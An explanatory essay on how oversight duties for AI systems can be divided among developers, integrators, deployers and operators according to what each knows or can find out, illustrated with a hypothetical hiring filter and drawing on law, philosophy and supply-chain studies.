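# Allocating oversight duties along the AI supply chain by what each party can know

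## The parties, their duties and why knowledge matters

An AI supply chain is the series of organisations and people that handle an AI system from its training to its daily use. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, a third buys the product, and somebody on the buyer's staff uses it. Overseeing the system means testing it, telling others about its faults, asking about what one doesn't know, watching it run and stepping in when it goes wrong. Laws, contracts and company policies divide this work among the parties, but a duty protects nobody if it falls to a party that lacks the knowledge it requires and has no way of getting it.

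What each party should oversee therefore depends heavily on what it knows or could find out. Philosophers have long studied the link between duty and knowledge, mostly in individuals. More recently, lawyers and computer scientists have studied it in AI, where the knowledge is spread across several firms.

### One product and its four parties

For example, a hiring filter can involve four parties. The developer is the company that trains a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. The integrator is a software vendor that uses the model to build a product that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and hides those below a cut-off. The deployer is a supermarket chain that buys the product to hire warehouse staff. The operator is a recruiter at the chain who opens the product every morning to decide whom to invite for interview.

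These words have no settled meaning outside this example, and readers will find them used differently in the law and the research. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model (one that can serve many uses, most of which its developer did not choose), or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Both the model company and the vendor are therefore providers. The vendor is also a "downstream provider" because it integrates a model into a system. The supermarket chain is a "deployer" because it uses the system under its own authority. The Act uses "operator" for all of these businesses, as well as importers and distributors, whereas in a factory or a control room the operator is the person at the controls. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which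 amended the Act in July 2026, did not change these definitions.

The legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) also depart from the Act's terms in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They use "deployer" for the intermediary that adapts a model for a particular use, and "user" for the firm that the Act calls a deployer. They find the Act's vocabulary unhelpful and want a separate word for intermediaries. Readers who miss this difference will think the scholars' remarks about software vendors are about employers.

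| Party | In the hiring example | EU AI Act | Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model company | Provider | Developer |
| Integrator | Software vendor | Provider, also downstream provider | Deployer |
| Deployer | Supermarket chain | Deployer | User |
| Operator | Recruiter | No separate name in Article 3 | No separate name |

One firm can hold two roles. If the supermarket chain had its own engineers build the filter, it would be both integrator and deployer, and also a provider in the Act's sense. Outsourcing also makes it less clear who the provider is. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the phrase about having a system "developed" doesn't specify how much control over a contractor makes the client a provider. The job applicants hold none of the four roles. Reed and colleagues call people in their position recipients, who experience what the AI does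 but had no part in producing it.

### Five duties

Testing a system means trying it out on purpose and recording the results. The vendor might feed the filter five hundred pairs of applications that match in everything except the applicant's name. Informing means passing on what one knows to a party that needs it, as when the model company tells the vendor that its model often misreads dates in scanned documents. Inquiring means seeking a fact one lacks, as when the supermarket chain asks the vendor whether anyone has tried the filter on people returning from long sick leave. Watching continues for as long as the system runs. Each month the chain compares how often the filter hides older applicants with how often it hides younger ones, and each week the recruiter reads a handful of hidden applications. Intervening means changing what the system does or undoing its effects. The recruiter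 might restore one application, the chain might switch the filter off, or the vendor might withdraw a faulty version.

Much of the literature defines "human oversight" more narrowly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically one with the authority to influence the system's operation or effects, and excludes engineering decisions. The five duties cover more because most of what the recruiter needs to supervise a system has to come from firms she will never deal with.

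*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of "responsibility": being a cause of an event, having the tasks or duties of a role, being liable to a legal penalty, and being morally responsible. Oversight duties belong to the role sense, and causation is a poor guide to who should have them. Under the paper's recommended test, a cause is any necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Suppose the filter hides a qualified applicant because the model misread a date. The model, the vendor's scoring formula and the chain's cut-off can all pass that test, so the model company, the vendor and the chain can all count as causes. This is the "problem of many hands", in which so many people shape a result that it is extremely difficult to trace it fairly to any one of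 them. Knowledge separates the parties better than causation does, because they differ so much in what they know.

### What blame requires

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for an act only if they acted with enough freedom (the control condition) and were suitably aware of what they were doing (the epistemic condition). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the epistemic condition with John, who presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems not to be to blame, at least if the mistake was not itself his fault.

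The entry lists four things that John may have to be aware of: what he is doing, what makes it morally significant, what could follow from it, and that he could do something else instead. All four also apply to the recruiter. If she raises the cut-off from 50 to 60 to get a shorter list, and this hides most applicants over the age of 55, blaming her is fair only if she had some idea that the cut-off hides people, that it hides older people in particular, that this matters, and that she could have left the setting alone.

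Philosophers disagree about how aware a person must have been of acting wrongly to be blamed for it. Volitionists trace all blame to a moment when the person consciously believed they were acting wrongly. Critics object that this would excuse nearly everyone. Capacitarians require only that the person should and could have been aware, given the available evidence, their opportunity to take it in and their mental capacities. The capacitarian standard suits a supply chain better because a company has no conscious thoughts to examine, but it does have evidence in its files and staff who could read it.

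*Don't blame me* (2026) applies the two conditions to people who oversee AI, so they can be responsible for a bad outcome only if their actions led to it and they understood the decision well enough. It also warns that overseers may become scapegoats if nobody tells them where their responsibility stops.

### From blame to duty

An oversight duty is a forward-looking responsibility. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of responsibility as an obligation to guard against a type of harm that comes with a person's role. For example, a driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon must guard against harm during an operation. The paper follows the legal philosopher R. A. Duff in holding that backward-looking responsibility, such as blame for what somebody did, depends on the forward-looking kind, so the duty has to be settled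 before anyone can say who failed in it.

*Must We Worry About Epistemic Shirkers?* (Bruno, 2024) sets out two views on whether ignorance limits a duty or only the blame for breaching it. On one view, the ignorant person does wrong but has an excuse. On the other, facts that a person cannot access create no obligations for that person. The choice between these views matters less for dividing up oversight work than for moral theory, because a recruiter who cannot recognise an error will not stop it, whether her failure is an excused wrong or no wrong at all.

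The principle behind the stricter view is "ought implies can": nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Its force depends on the meaning of "can". van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, set out ten readings in a formal logic of choice. One of the weakest is

⊗ᵢφ → ◇φ

which means that if agent *i* ought to bring about φ, then φ is possible at present. A stronger reading brings in the agent:

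⊗ᵢφ → ◇[i]φ

Here *i* must have an available choice that guarantees φ, so φ must be something this particular person could make happen, not just something that could happen.

Even the stronger formula allows a duty that nobody could reliably carry out. Suppose the filter hides two hundred applications in a day, nine of them by mistake, and each has a "restore" button. The recruiter is free to click exactly those nine buttons, so she has a choice that guarantees the right result, and by the formula she "can" correct the errors. But nothing on her screen shows which nine they are, so she would pick them only by extraordinary luck. Van Berkel and Lyon mention that "ability" can also mean know-how, or what a person could learn to do. Oversight needs a definition of that kind.

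Scheall and Crutchfield (2025), in *The misplaced, if not erroneous, nature of many obligation attributions*, argue that "can" always involves knowledge, so "ought" implies "knows enough to". Their example is a perfectly ethical physician who must decide for an unconscious patient and knows nothing of the patient's interests or wishes. However good the physician's character, acting on those wishes is not an available option. When a person knows something but not enough, Scheall and Crutchfield hold that the duty extends only as far as the person can succeed without depending on luck. They recommend saying that the person ought to do something to the extent that their knowledge permits.

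Scheall and Crutchfield's case rests partly on definition, since they count abilities and capacities of every sort as knowledge. Most people would not say that a recruiter lacks knowledge because her software has no "restore" button. This section needs only the narrower claim that some inabilities consist in not knowing, and that these cancel a duty, or at least defeat its purpose, as surely as a missing button does. Scheall and Crutchfield also point out that being unable to do something removes the duty to do it without creating a duty to refrain. A recruiter who doesn't know enough to have a duty to restore applications is still permitted to restore one that looks odd to her.

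The recruiter could restore all two hundred applications every day, or refuse to use the filter, without knowing which nine are wrong, but either would amount to not having a filter, and whether to have one is the supermarket chain's decision. Baum and colleagues hold that where a system cannot be made genuinely open to oversight, the obligation is to defer its use. The duty that the recruiter cannot carry out is therefore replaced by a different duty for her employer, which can know that its staff cannot spot the errors.

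### Known, knowable and out of reach

The phrase "can know" blurs the differences between three situations. A party may already know a fact, as when the recruiter sees an applicant's score. It may be able to find the fact out with reasonable effort. For example, the supermarket chain may never have checked whether the filter hides older applicants more often, but if it has their ages on file, an analyst could check in an afternoon. Or the party may be unable to find the fact out. A supermarket, for instance, usually can't find out what text the model was trained on.

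In his version of the epistemic condition, Bruno defines the middle case with the phrase "with reasonable effort", and he says an effort can be unreasonable because of its difficulty or its cost. Difficulty ranges from reading a text open in front of you, through basic internet research, to recovering a lost ancient document. If someone offers you a paper showing that your best friend needs help, but only in exchange for everything you own, the fact is easy to get, but you are blameless for not getting it because of the cost. Bruno leaves open at what point an effort becomes unreasonable. For firms, that will presumably depend on how much harm knowing the fact could prevent.

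A party that could find out a fact has a separate duty to inquire. The philosopher Gideon Rosen calls such duties procedural epistemic obligations, which he defines as requirements "to take certain steps to inform yourself" about matters that might affect whether your conduct is permissible (quoted in Pongiglione 2021). Pongiglione writes that they derive from other moral obligations, such as the obligation to avoid causing harm. For example, John should not hurt Mary, so he should read the booklet the fitness centre gave him when he started, or the sign above the button. These other obligations also limit the duty to inquire. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) observes that a duty to question all one's beliefs would be poor advice, and that a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" would be too vague to help. A useful duty of inquiry should specify what to find out and which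 other duty the inquiry serves.

It should also name an activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts duties of inquiry, which concern what people do, with norms that demand awareness itself, and becoming aware of something is arguably not an action at all. A rule that the chain must "be aware of age bias" asks for a state of mind. A rule that it must compare rejection rates by age every month asks for something it can schedule and an inspector can verify. Firms have reason to prefer the vaguer rule, because careful monitoring produces the evidence on which a regulator can later hold them liable. As Reed and colleagues put it, regulated firms "will naturally prefer ignorance". (Ignorance that a party has chosen is a weak excuse, which matters for any rule that ties duties to knowledge.)

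A party may not know that there is anything to find out. *You Oughta Know* argues that a person has a moral obligation to acquire certain knowledge on two conditions, that they are aware of the knowledge and that they can access it. The supermarket chain may fail the first condition, because it cannot ask about misread dates if it has never occurred to anyone there that the model misreads them. Somebody else then has to tell it. *How We Fail to Know* (2021) suggests that our obligations about knowledge extend to what other people know, and that a group can hold them jointly where no member could do the work alone. That supports the duty to inform, since a fact the chain cannot reach may be in the model company's test records, and the company can tell the vendor, who can tell the chain, with very little effort.

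### What makes an overseer effective

Knowledge is only part of what an overseer needs. Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk, and they identify four conditions a person must meet to achieve it.

Causal power means being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives no causal power, and neither does a "restore" button if the interview slots were full before the recruiter pressed it. Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what the risk is, which action would avert it and what else that action would bring about. The knowledge need not be perfect. Self-control means being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. A badly sleep-deprived person may lack it, and so may someone whose job of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that anyone's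 mind would wander.

The remaining condition, fitting intentions, requires that the person wants to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues give an example from hiring. An HR manager must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the system's rankings. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, the two tasks conflict, and the manager may not act on the intention to reduce unfairness.

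Under their definition, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control over a risk is morally responsible for dealing with it. An effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. This conceptual analysis draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. It deliberately leaves open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because a factory robot and an admissions tool require different amounts. It doesn't measure how often real overseers meet the conditions.

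The analysis also concerns single persons, but in a supply chain different parties can meet different conditions. The model company knows that its model misreads dates but cannot intervene in any one application, while the recruiter can intervene but has never heard of the problem. Sterz and colleagues allow for shared responsibility only where each party meets the conditions of responsibility in full, and here neither does. A later framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), comes closer to addressing this difficulty by adding coordination to what overseers need when several of them divide the work. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who say more bluntly that accountability is coherent only when the responsible party has knowledge and control at the same time.

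### Why no party sees the whole system

Reed and colleagues find that no single party in the chain has a complete picture of how the system works. Developers understand their models' limits and known failure modes, but they don't know how people will use the models. The firms in the middle adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs, though they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers. The firms that use the product know best what they use it for, and therefore what would happen if it failed, but they may not know about faults that someone further up the chain has already found. Putting the whole regulatory burden on one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

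Their account rests on legal and conceptual argument rather than a survey of what firms know, and it treats the firm using the AI as one party. But the supermarket chain and its recruiter see different things. The recruiter reads individual applications and may notice that a strong candidate has a strangely low score. The chain can analyse thousands of scores together and find a pattern that the recruiter would never see in a morning's work. The chain should therefore have the duty to watch for unequal rejection rates, and the recruiter should have the duty to recheck odd cases.

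Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the firm at the end of the chain may not know about a risk, and each calls for a different duty. One is that suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. A duty to inform would, for example, require the model company to share its file on misread dates. Another is that a supplier may not know it has created a risk. If the vendor never tried its scoring formula on applicants with gaps in their work history, it has nothing to pass on, so a duty to test is needed.

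The hardest risks to assign arise from interactions between the parts. Suppose the model company has recorded that its model drops dates it cannot read, which is harmless in most uses. The vendor's formula treats a missing date as a gap in employment and deducts a few points, which is harmless when dates are seldom missing. The supermarket chain then invites applicants to photograph their paper CVs, and sets the cut-off just above the score that many of them now receive. Each firm could have checked its own part and found it sound. The fault arises only when the parts are combined, and the earliest evidence of it is in the chain's figures on which applicants the filter hides.

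## Listing what each party knows and could find out

A knowledge map is a table of the facts needed to oversee one risk. It shows who holds each fact, who else could obtain it, and how much money or effort that would take. It should also show when someone first learns the fact and how soon it goes out of date, because a duty to test before release is useless if the fact it depends on emerges only afterwards.

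The risk has to be defined narrowly, because a broad one such as "the filter is unfair" would require hundreds of facts. About ten are enough for "the filter hides qualified applicants because it has misread their CVs". The table below lists these facts for the supermarket chain's hiring filter. Both the filter and the entries are hypothetical, and the costs are rough guesses of the kind a project manager could write down in a day.

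| Fact | Who holds it | Who else could obtain it | Cost | When anyone learns it | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Model company | Vendor, in summary | Low to ask, prohibitive to reconstruct | Before release | With each new model |
| Tested limits | Model company | Vendor, by repeating the tests on CVs | Several days' work | Before release | With each new version |
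| Known failures, such as misread dates | Model company | Vendor, then the chain, if told | One message | Before release, then from complaints | With each new version or fault report |
| Fine-tuning (extra training for this product) | Vendor | Chain, by asking | One question, which the vendor may refuse | Before sale | When the vendor retrains |
| Prompt and scoring formula | Vendor | Chain, by asking or by sending in trial CVs | An afternoon to a week | Before sale | With any edit, perhaps the same day |
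| Cut-off and other settings | Chain | Vendor and recruiter, from the settings page | Minutes | At set-up | When someone changes them |
| Model version now running | Model company | Vendor, by asking or by automatic checks | Small | At each update | At the next update, announced or not |
| Who applies, and how they send their CVs | Chain | Vendor, from the chain's figures | An afternoon | In the first weeks of use | With each hiring campaign |
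| Live inputs | Vendor and chain; recruiter sees a few | Chain's analyst, in bulk | An afternoon, plus privacy checks | Daily | Daily |
| Which hidden applicants were qualified | Nobody | Recruiter, by reading a random sample | About an hour for 20 applications | Days after the filter hides them | Within a month or so |

The list is useful because it shows where the party that needs a fact doesn't have it. A message from the model company would close the gap over misread dates, but other gaps are harder to close. Nobody knows which hidden applicants were qualified, and nobody will find out by accident, because hidden applicants never get the interview that would prove the filter wrong. Someone has to read hidden applications on purpose, and the sample should be random, because the ones that happen to catch the recruiter's eye are poor evidence of how often the filter errs.

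What each party can know also depends on when it looks. When the model company releases its model, it can't know that a supermarket will later invite people to photograph their paper CVs. It can test the model on photographed documents in general, but only the supermarket can check what these applicants send, and only after applications open.

### Filling in the entries

Parties can be wrong even about their own practices. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, a 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, draws on evidence from over 30 employers that volunteered to discuss their recruitment tools. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), most of them thought the tools only supported their decisions, but the evidence showed otherwise. The regulator's key finding, quoted by the legal publisher Chambers, was that many were probably relying on "solely automated decisions". Volunteers may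 not be typical, though one might expect them to manage their tools better than employers that didn't volunteer. If the supermarket chain writes "the recruiter decides" in its map, it should support this by counting how many hidden applications she opens.

How finely to divide the facts depends on who is looking. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, note that an outside auditor may see a content-moderation service as a single component, while its provider sees a model, filters on the model's output and queues for human review. Likewise, "prompt and scoring formula" is one row in a list for the whole chain but might be a dozen in the vendor's own list. A sensible rule is to split a row whenever different parties hold different parts of it.

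### Why a risk stays hidden

Reed and colleagues identify three causes of hidden risk: secrecy, a creator's ignorance, and interaction between components. Each looks different in a knowledge map.

On the map, a secret is a fact that one party knows and the others can't easily find out. The other parties at least know what to ask for, but they may not get an answer, because large AI providers deal with most customers on standard contracts and depend very little on any one of them. Some laws do give customers a right to certain information. The map should record any refusal, so that nobody later mistakes an unanswered question for a finding that nothing is wrong.

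If the creator is unaware of a risk, the map will omit it or, worse, contain a confident but wrong entry. For example, a vendor might delete names from CVs and record that its filter cannot tell applicants' ethnicity. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in Singapore in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They turned 100 neutral CVs into 4,000 variants representing four ethnicities and two genders, using details that usually survive anonymisation, such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. They conclude that these details can materially affect automated hiring outcomes.

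Interaction is the hardest cause to spot because every row can be complete and correct. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied hiring pipelines in which one language model summarises a résumé and another judges the summary. The researchers generated nearly a million summaries with four models, changing the names on the résumés to suggest different races and genders. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative wording varied subtly with the name, mostly at the extremes and especially in open-source models. In a simulated hiring round, a judging model turned these differences in wording into instability in both directions, which conventional fairness audits might miss. An audit that compares group averages could find no difference even when individual applicants' results change with their names.

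Neumann and Singh call the build-up of such effects a cascade. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and the passing remark becomes a formal report. This can happen without any component breaking down. The list should therefore have a row for each connection between components. For the hiring filter, one row would be "what the scoring formula does with a missing date", which the vendor could find out by running CVs through the whole product.

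### The accountability horizon

A party can't fill in a row about a firm it has never heard of. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which a party cannot see who else is involved or what they do. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but often nothing further. The supermarket chain knows its vendor and may know the model company, but it probably doesn't know who runs the servers or who labelled the training data. The model company knows the vendor but may never learn that a supermarket is involved.

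Identifying a firm also doesn't establish what it knows. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a risk assessment needs facts about how a system was made and what it is for, and that often no party knows enough about both. They conclude that risk management, the approach behind the EU AI Act, is arguably unsuitable for AI supply chains.

That conclusion counts strongly against any rule that makes one party assess everything, but less against a rule that divides the assessment. The model company can report on date-reading and the chain on photographed CVs without either seeing the whole system, though someone must still assess how the parts work together. The argument is also conceptual, since Cobbe and colleagues reason from how firms sell AI over the internet and don't measure how much real firms can find out about the rest of their supply chain.

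*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the idea by drawing the chain as a graph, in which each component is a point and an arrow runs from each component to those built from it. A party that can see only *m* links back cannot see interactions between components further away. Suppose the vendor can see one link back. It buys a set of sample CVs for fine-tuning, unaware that the model company trained on data from the same source. The resulting model may be overconfident on CVs of that type, and the vendor has no reason to look for the problem.

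Cobbe and colleagues suggest several ways to widen the horizon. Firms could track data as it flows from one company to the next, the law could require them to disclose their arrangements, and AI providers could check their customers' identities and purposes, as banks do. Customer checks reach only a step or two down the chain. Documents such as model cards, in which a developer states a model's uses, test results and limits, help less because they describe one point in the chain and include little about who connects to whom. A limited horizon also makes record-keeping harder, because a firm that doesn't know whom it will have to answer to can't easily tell which records to keep.

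Some chains also change from one use to the next. A photographed CV may go through an image-reading service that a typed one does not. With AI agents, which choose their own tools as they work, Neumann and Singh expect a new chain to form during each task. A map can list in advance the services an agent is allowed to call, but finding out which ones it called requires a log.

### Facts that engineers leave to someone else

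A firm may fail to collect a fact it could easily find out if nobody there thinks collecting it is their job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI. The group included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with over 100,000 workers, as well as four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects.

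Participants readily accepted that AI could do harm, but nearly always assigned the work of preventing it to someone else in the supply chain. One who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels. An engineer who assembled translation demos from existing parts said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Further down the chain, the technical lead of a firm making virtual-reality software for defence clients said that programme managers stood between him and the users, so he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

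Widder and Nafus link this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that a programmer can use one without knowing how it works inside. Modularity lets large teams work quickly by deliberately hiding information. In their account, engineers extend this habit from code to people, and come to treat customers and those affected as somebody else's responsibility, which they don't need to know about.

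Some of the missing facts would have been easy to get. One engineer watched the videos that a client had sent for an "object tracking" project and saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night. The system would have flagged workers on break as doing nothing. Her team neglected the project until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person who watched the videos. At another company, a researcher who regularly talked to customers said that software engineers often filled in the ethics assessments, although he might have had more to contribute. One team had a contractor write its first model card. A knowledge map should therefore name both the company and the job within it, or the question will go to somebody who cannot answer it.

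Learning about customers also gets harder as a firm grows. One participant knew all his product's clients but expected to lose track of them once there were 10,000. The model company might reasonably ask its first 50 customers what they are building, but need an automated form to ask the next 50,000.

The study shows how these engineers reasoned, but it can't establish how common such reasoning is. All but one were men, many were recruited through personal contacts, and the interviews took place before chatbots became widespread. The study also can't separate the effect of modularity from the effects of money and time. One participant said his working week had no hours set aside for responsible AI.

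### Measurements of the supply chain

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, try to record who supplies whom from public sources. They started with 36 large model providers and searched Google for news of their partnerships and deals in each month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract every relationship it found in over 13,000 documents. After they merged duplicate names and dropped organisations that seldom appeared, the network had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

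The Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measure how unevenly the links between companies are spread. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every company has the same number of links and 1 when one company has them all. The HHI is the sum of the squares of the companies' shares, HHI = Σ*s*ᵢ², and its inverse, 1/HHI, is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration.

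| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Share of links held by top 10% | 1/HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All company links | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

The links among 1,204 companies that deal in models are as concentrated as if 28 companies held equal shares of them. When a large developer discloses a fault, the disclosure can therefore reach the makers of many products at once, but a single vendor has little power to make that developer disclose it.

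These figures count reported relationships, not sales, and are skewed towards the biggest providers because the search began with them. The team verified only 50 relationships by hand. Of these, 45 were correct in every field, one had the wrong status and four had sources that could no longer be checked. The dataset includes some two-step chains, such as ByteDance's access to OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence, but public documents leave out private contracts. The dataset is therefore unlikely to include the contract between a small hiring-software vendor and its image-reading service, so the supermarket chain would still have to ask about it.

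Hopkins and colleagues measured what happens to information as it passes along a chain. Suppose an employer must explain a rejection, but several suppliers' models shaped the score. Each supplier explains its own part with a simple approximation, and the employer combines them. If *e*_d is the expected squared error in the explanation from the top of a chain of *d* models, the error *e*₁ in the employer's final explanation satisfies

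*e*₁ ≤ *C*^(d−1) · *e*_d + *K* · (1 + *C* + … + *C*^(d−2))

where *C* and *K* are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy the explanations are. If *C* were 2, an error at the top of a four-model chain could be eight times as large at the bottom, before counting the second term, which comes from errors added on the way. In simulations with small neural networks, explanations drifted further from the truth as chains grew longer and each model had more suppliers. People who followed them would have had to change more about themselves to reverse a decision. The employer could avoid the problem by querying the suppliers' models directly, but that can take hundreds or thousands of queries for each explanation and raise costs by orders of magnitude.

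Their other experiment concerns design choices. They trained over 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds, using the photograph's background as a proxy for a sensitive trait such as race. They first trained base models under fairness constraints of varying strength, then fine-tuned them under further constraints. The stronger the constraint on the base model, the more accuracy the fine-tuned model lost for a given level of fairness. The upstream constraint also affected this trade-off more than the downstream one. Fine-tuning could undo the original constraint, but only by compromising other goals.

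The experiment undermines the assumption that a vendor can ignore how the developer trained a model because fine-tuning will override that training. However, bird photographs are very different from CVs, and the experiment does not show that its result holds for large language models. The training row of the map should cover the developer's fairness targets as well as its data.

### Silent updates, unknown suppliers and missing records

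A map of what each party knows can become outdated within months, even if the supermarket chain changes no settings. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested how often the models behind online services change. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and even a small change to the model shifts those probabilities. The researchers queried 189 services from 10 providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and which customers might expect to stay the same. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

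The changes are only suspected, because a statistical shift doesn't reveal its cause. But watching for them is cheap, and the researchers put their method's yearly cost at $0.14, against $146 and $332 for two alternatives. Their method needs the probabilities, which many services withhold. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers, and demonstrates it on 131 services from 34 providers. The paper also cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok. The hiring vendor could run such a check every hour. An alarm would show only that something had changed, so the vendor would then have to repeat its tests on CVs to learn whether the change matters.

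The list will be incomplete if some suppliers have not been identified. Hopkins and colleagues describe a hiring tool built on a candidate-scoring model, which relies on a text-extraction tool, which in turn relies on software that reads scanned documents. An employer that doesn't know about the scanning software will blame the language model for every misread date. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) offers a starting list by dividing the supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, each with its own suppliers. The employer can ask its vendor to name a supplier under each heading, and write "unknown" where the vendor will not or cannot answer.

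Poor records make it impossible to check the map after something goes wrong. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, write that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the settings, the thresholds or any later processing. They write as practitioners and don't count how many firms do this. In the hiring filter, if an applicant rejected in October complains in December, the log contains only a CV and a score of 47. Nobody can tell whether the model, the scoring formula or the cut-off had changed since the vendor's tests in spring.

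The record should include wording that looks trivial. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested how brittle anti-bias instructions are by adding company names, job locations and descriptions of company culture to hiring prompts. A supermarket's HR department might paste in a paragraph like this without telling the vendor. If the vendor stores the full prompt, model version, settings and cut-off with each score, an analyst can rerun the disputed CV under the same conditions, provided the model company still offers the old version.

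## Choosing a rule for assigning each duty

A knowledge map shows who knows each fact and who could find it out, but two people could agree on every entry and still disagree about who should hold each duty. One might assign a duty to the firm that already knows about the risk, and the other to the firm that can stop it. The law and the academic literature offer at least five rules for assigning duties, and the choice of rule changes which party gets the duty.

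The rules are easiest to compare on a single risk, and the one used here is that the hiring filter hides qualified applicants because it misreads the dates on their CVs. Suppose 200 employers use the filter, including the supermarket chain. The model company has a file showing that its model misreads dates in scanned documents, but has not shared it. The chain has begun to accept photographed CVs. It sets the cut-off and can switch the filter off. Its recruiter can restore any application but has never heard of the problem. The names in the table are labels for this comparison, not standard terms.

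| Rule | Who gets the duty | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge rule | Whoever knows of the risk | Model company |
| Control rule | Whoever can change the outcome | Supermarket chain and recruiter, among others |
| Combined rule | Whoever has both knowledge and control | On a strict reading, nobody |
| Cheapest-avoider rule | Whoever can weigh the risk and act on it at least cost | Model company for date-reading in general, each employer for its own applicants |
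| User rule | The regulated firm that uses the system, whatever it knew | Supermarket chain |

### Knowledge or control on its own

The knowledge rule fits the principle that nobody has a duty they don't know enough to carry out. It is easy to apply because the map shows who knows what. It is clearly right for the duty to inform, since a firm can only pass on what it has learned. For example, the model company should tell the vendor about the misread dates because no other party could.

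The rule gives the wrong party the duty to intervene, because the model company can't restore an application or change the chain's cut-off. It also fails when nobody yet has the fact. No one knows which hidden applicants were qualified, so no one would have a duty to find out. Worse, a firm could reduce its duties by learning less.

The control rule is closer to how regulation normally works. According to Reed and colleagues, the usual assumption is that people who control a process can answer for what they control. Who has control depends partly on how a firm sells its AI. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a literature review for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes seven basic arrangements. In one, a customer can only send queries to a developer's model over the internet. Only the developer can alter the model or its data, and it can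 also forbid some uses and monitor what customers do. Brown suggests that a regulator could make the developer primarily responsible in this case. In another, the developer sells code that the customer uses to train a model on its own data, so the developer knows less about the resulting model and has less control over it. The same hiring product could therefore need a different division of duties if the vendor changed how it bought its model.

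But control is of little use without knowledge, as the recruiter's "restore" buttons show. AI agents make the problem harder because, as Reed and colleagues point out, the user chooses the goal while the agent chooses the means. A supermarket that asks an agent to fill forty warehouse posts by Friday controls the request, but it may learn only afterwards whom the agent contacted and whom it ignored. Control is also not generally sufficient for legal responsibility. Reed and colleagues note that a person's responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine depends on what that person could foresee and what precautions they took.

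### Requiring knowledge and control together

The obvious fix is to require both knowledge and the ability to act. Reed and colleagues attribute this position to Fraser and Suzor's *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025). Its appeal is fairness, since a party that can't act on what it knows can only warn somebody, and a party that can act but doesn't know is guessing.

But AI supply chains tend to separate the two, so the combined rule, read strictly, would leave many risks, including the misread dates, with no one to deal with them.

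How strict the rule is depends on what a party has to know. Fraser and Suzor draw on "system safety", an approach that treats a hazard as a set of technical and social conditions rather than one wrong output with one technical cause. The conditions include what the system allows people to do, where they use it and how they organise their work. On this view, the supermarket needs to foresee that phone photographs, an automatic cut-off and a recruiter in a hurry are a bad combination, but not that the model will read "2019" as "2010" on a particular CV. The supermarket can foresee the danger of that combination, and it controls all three conditions.

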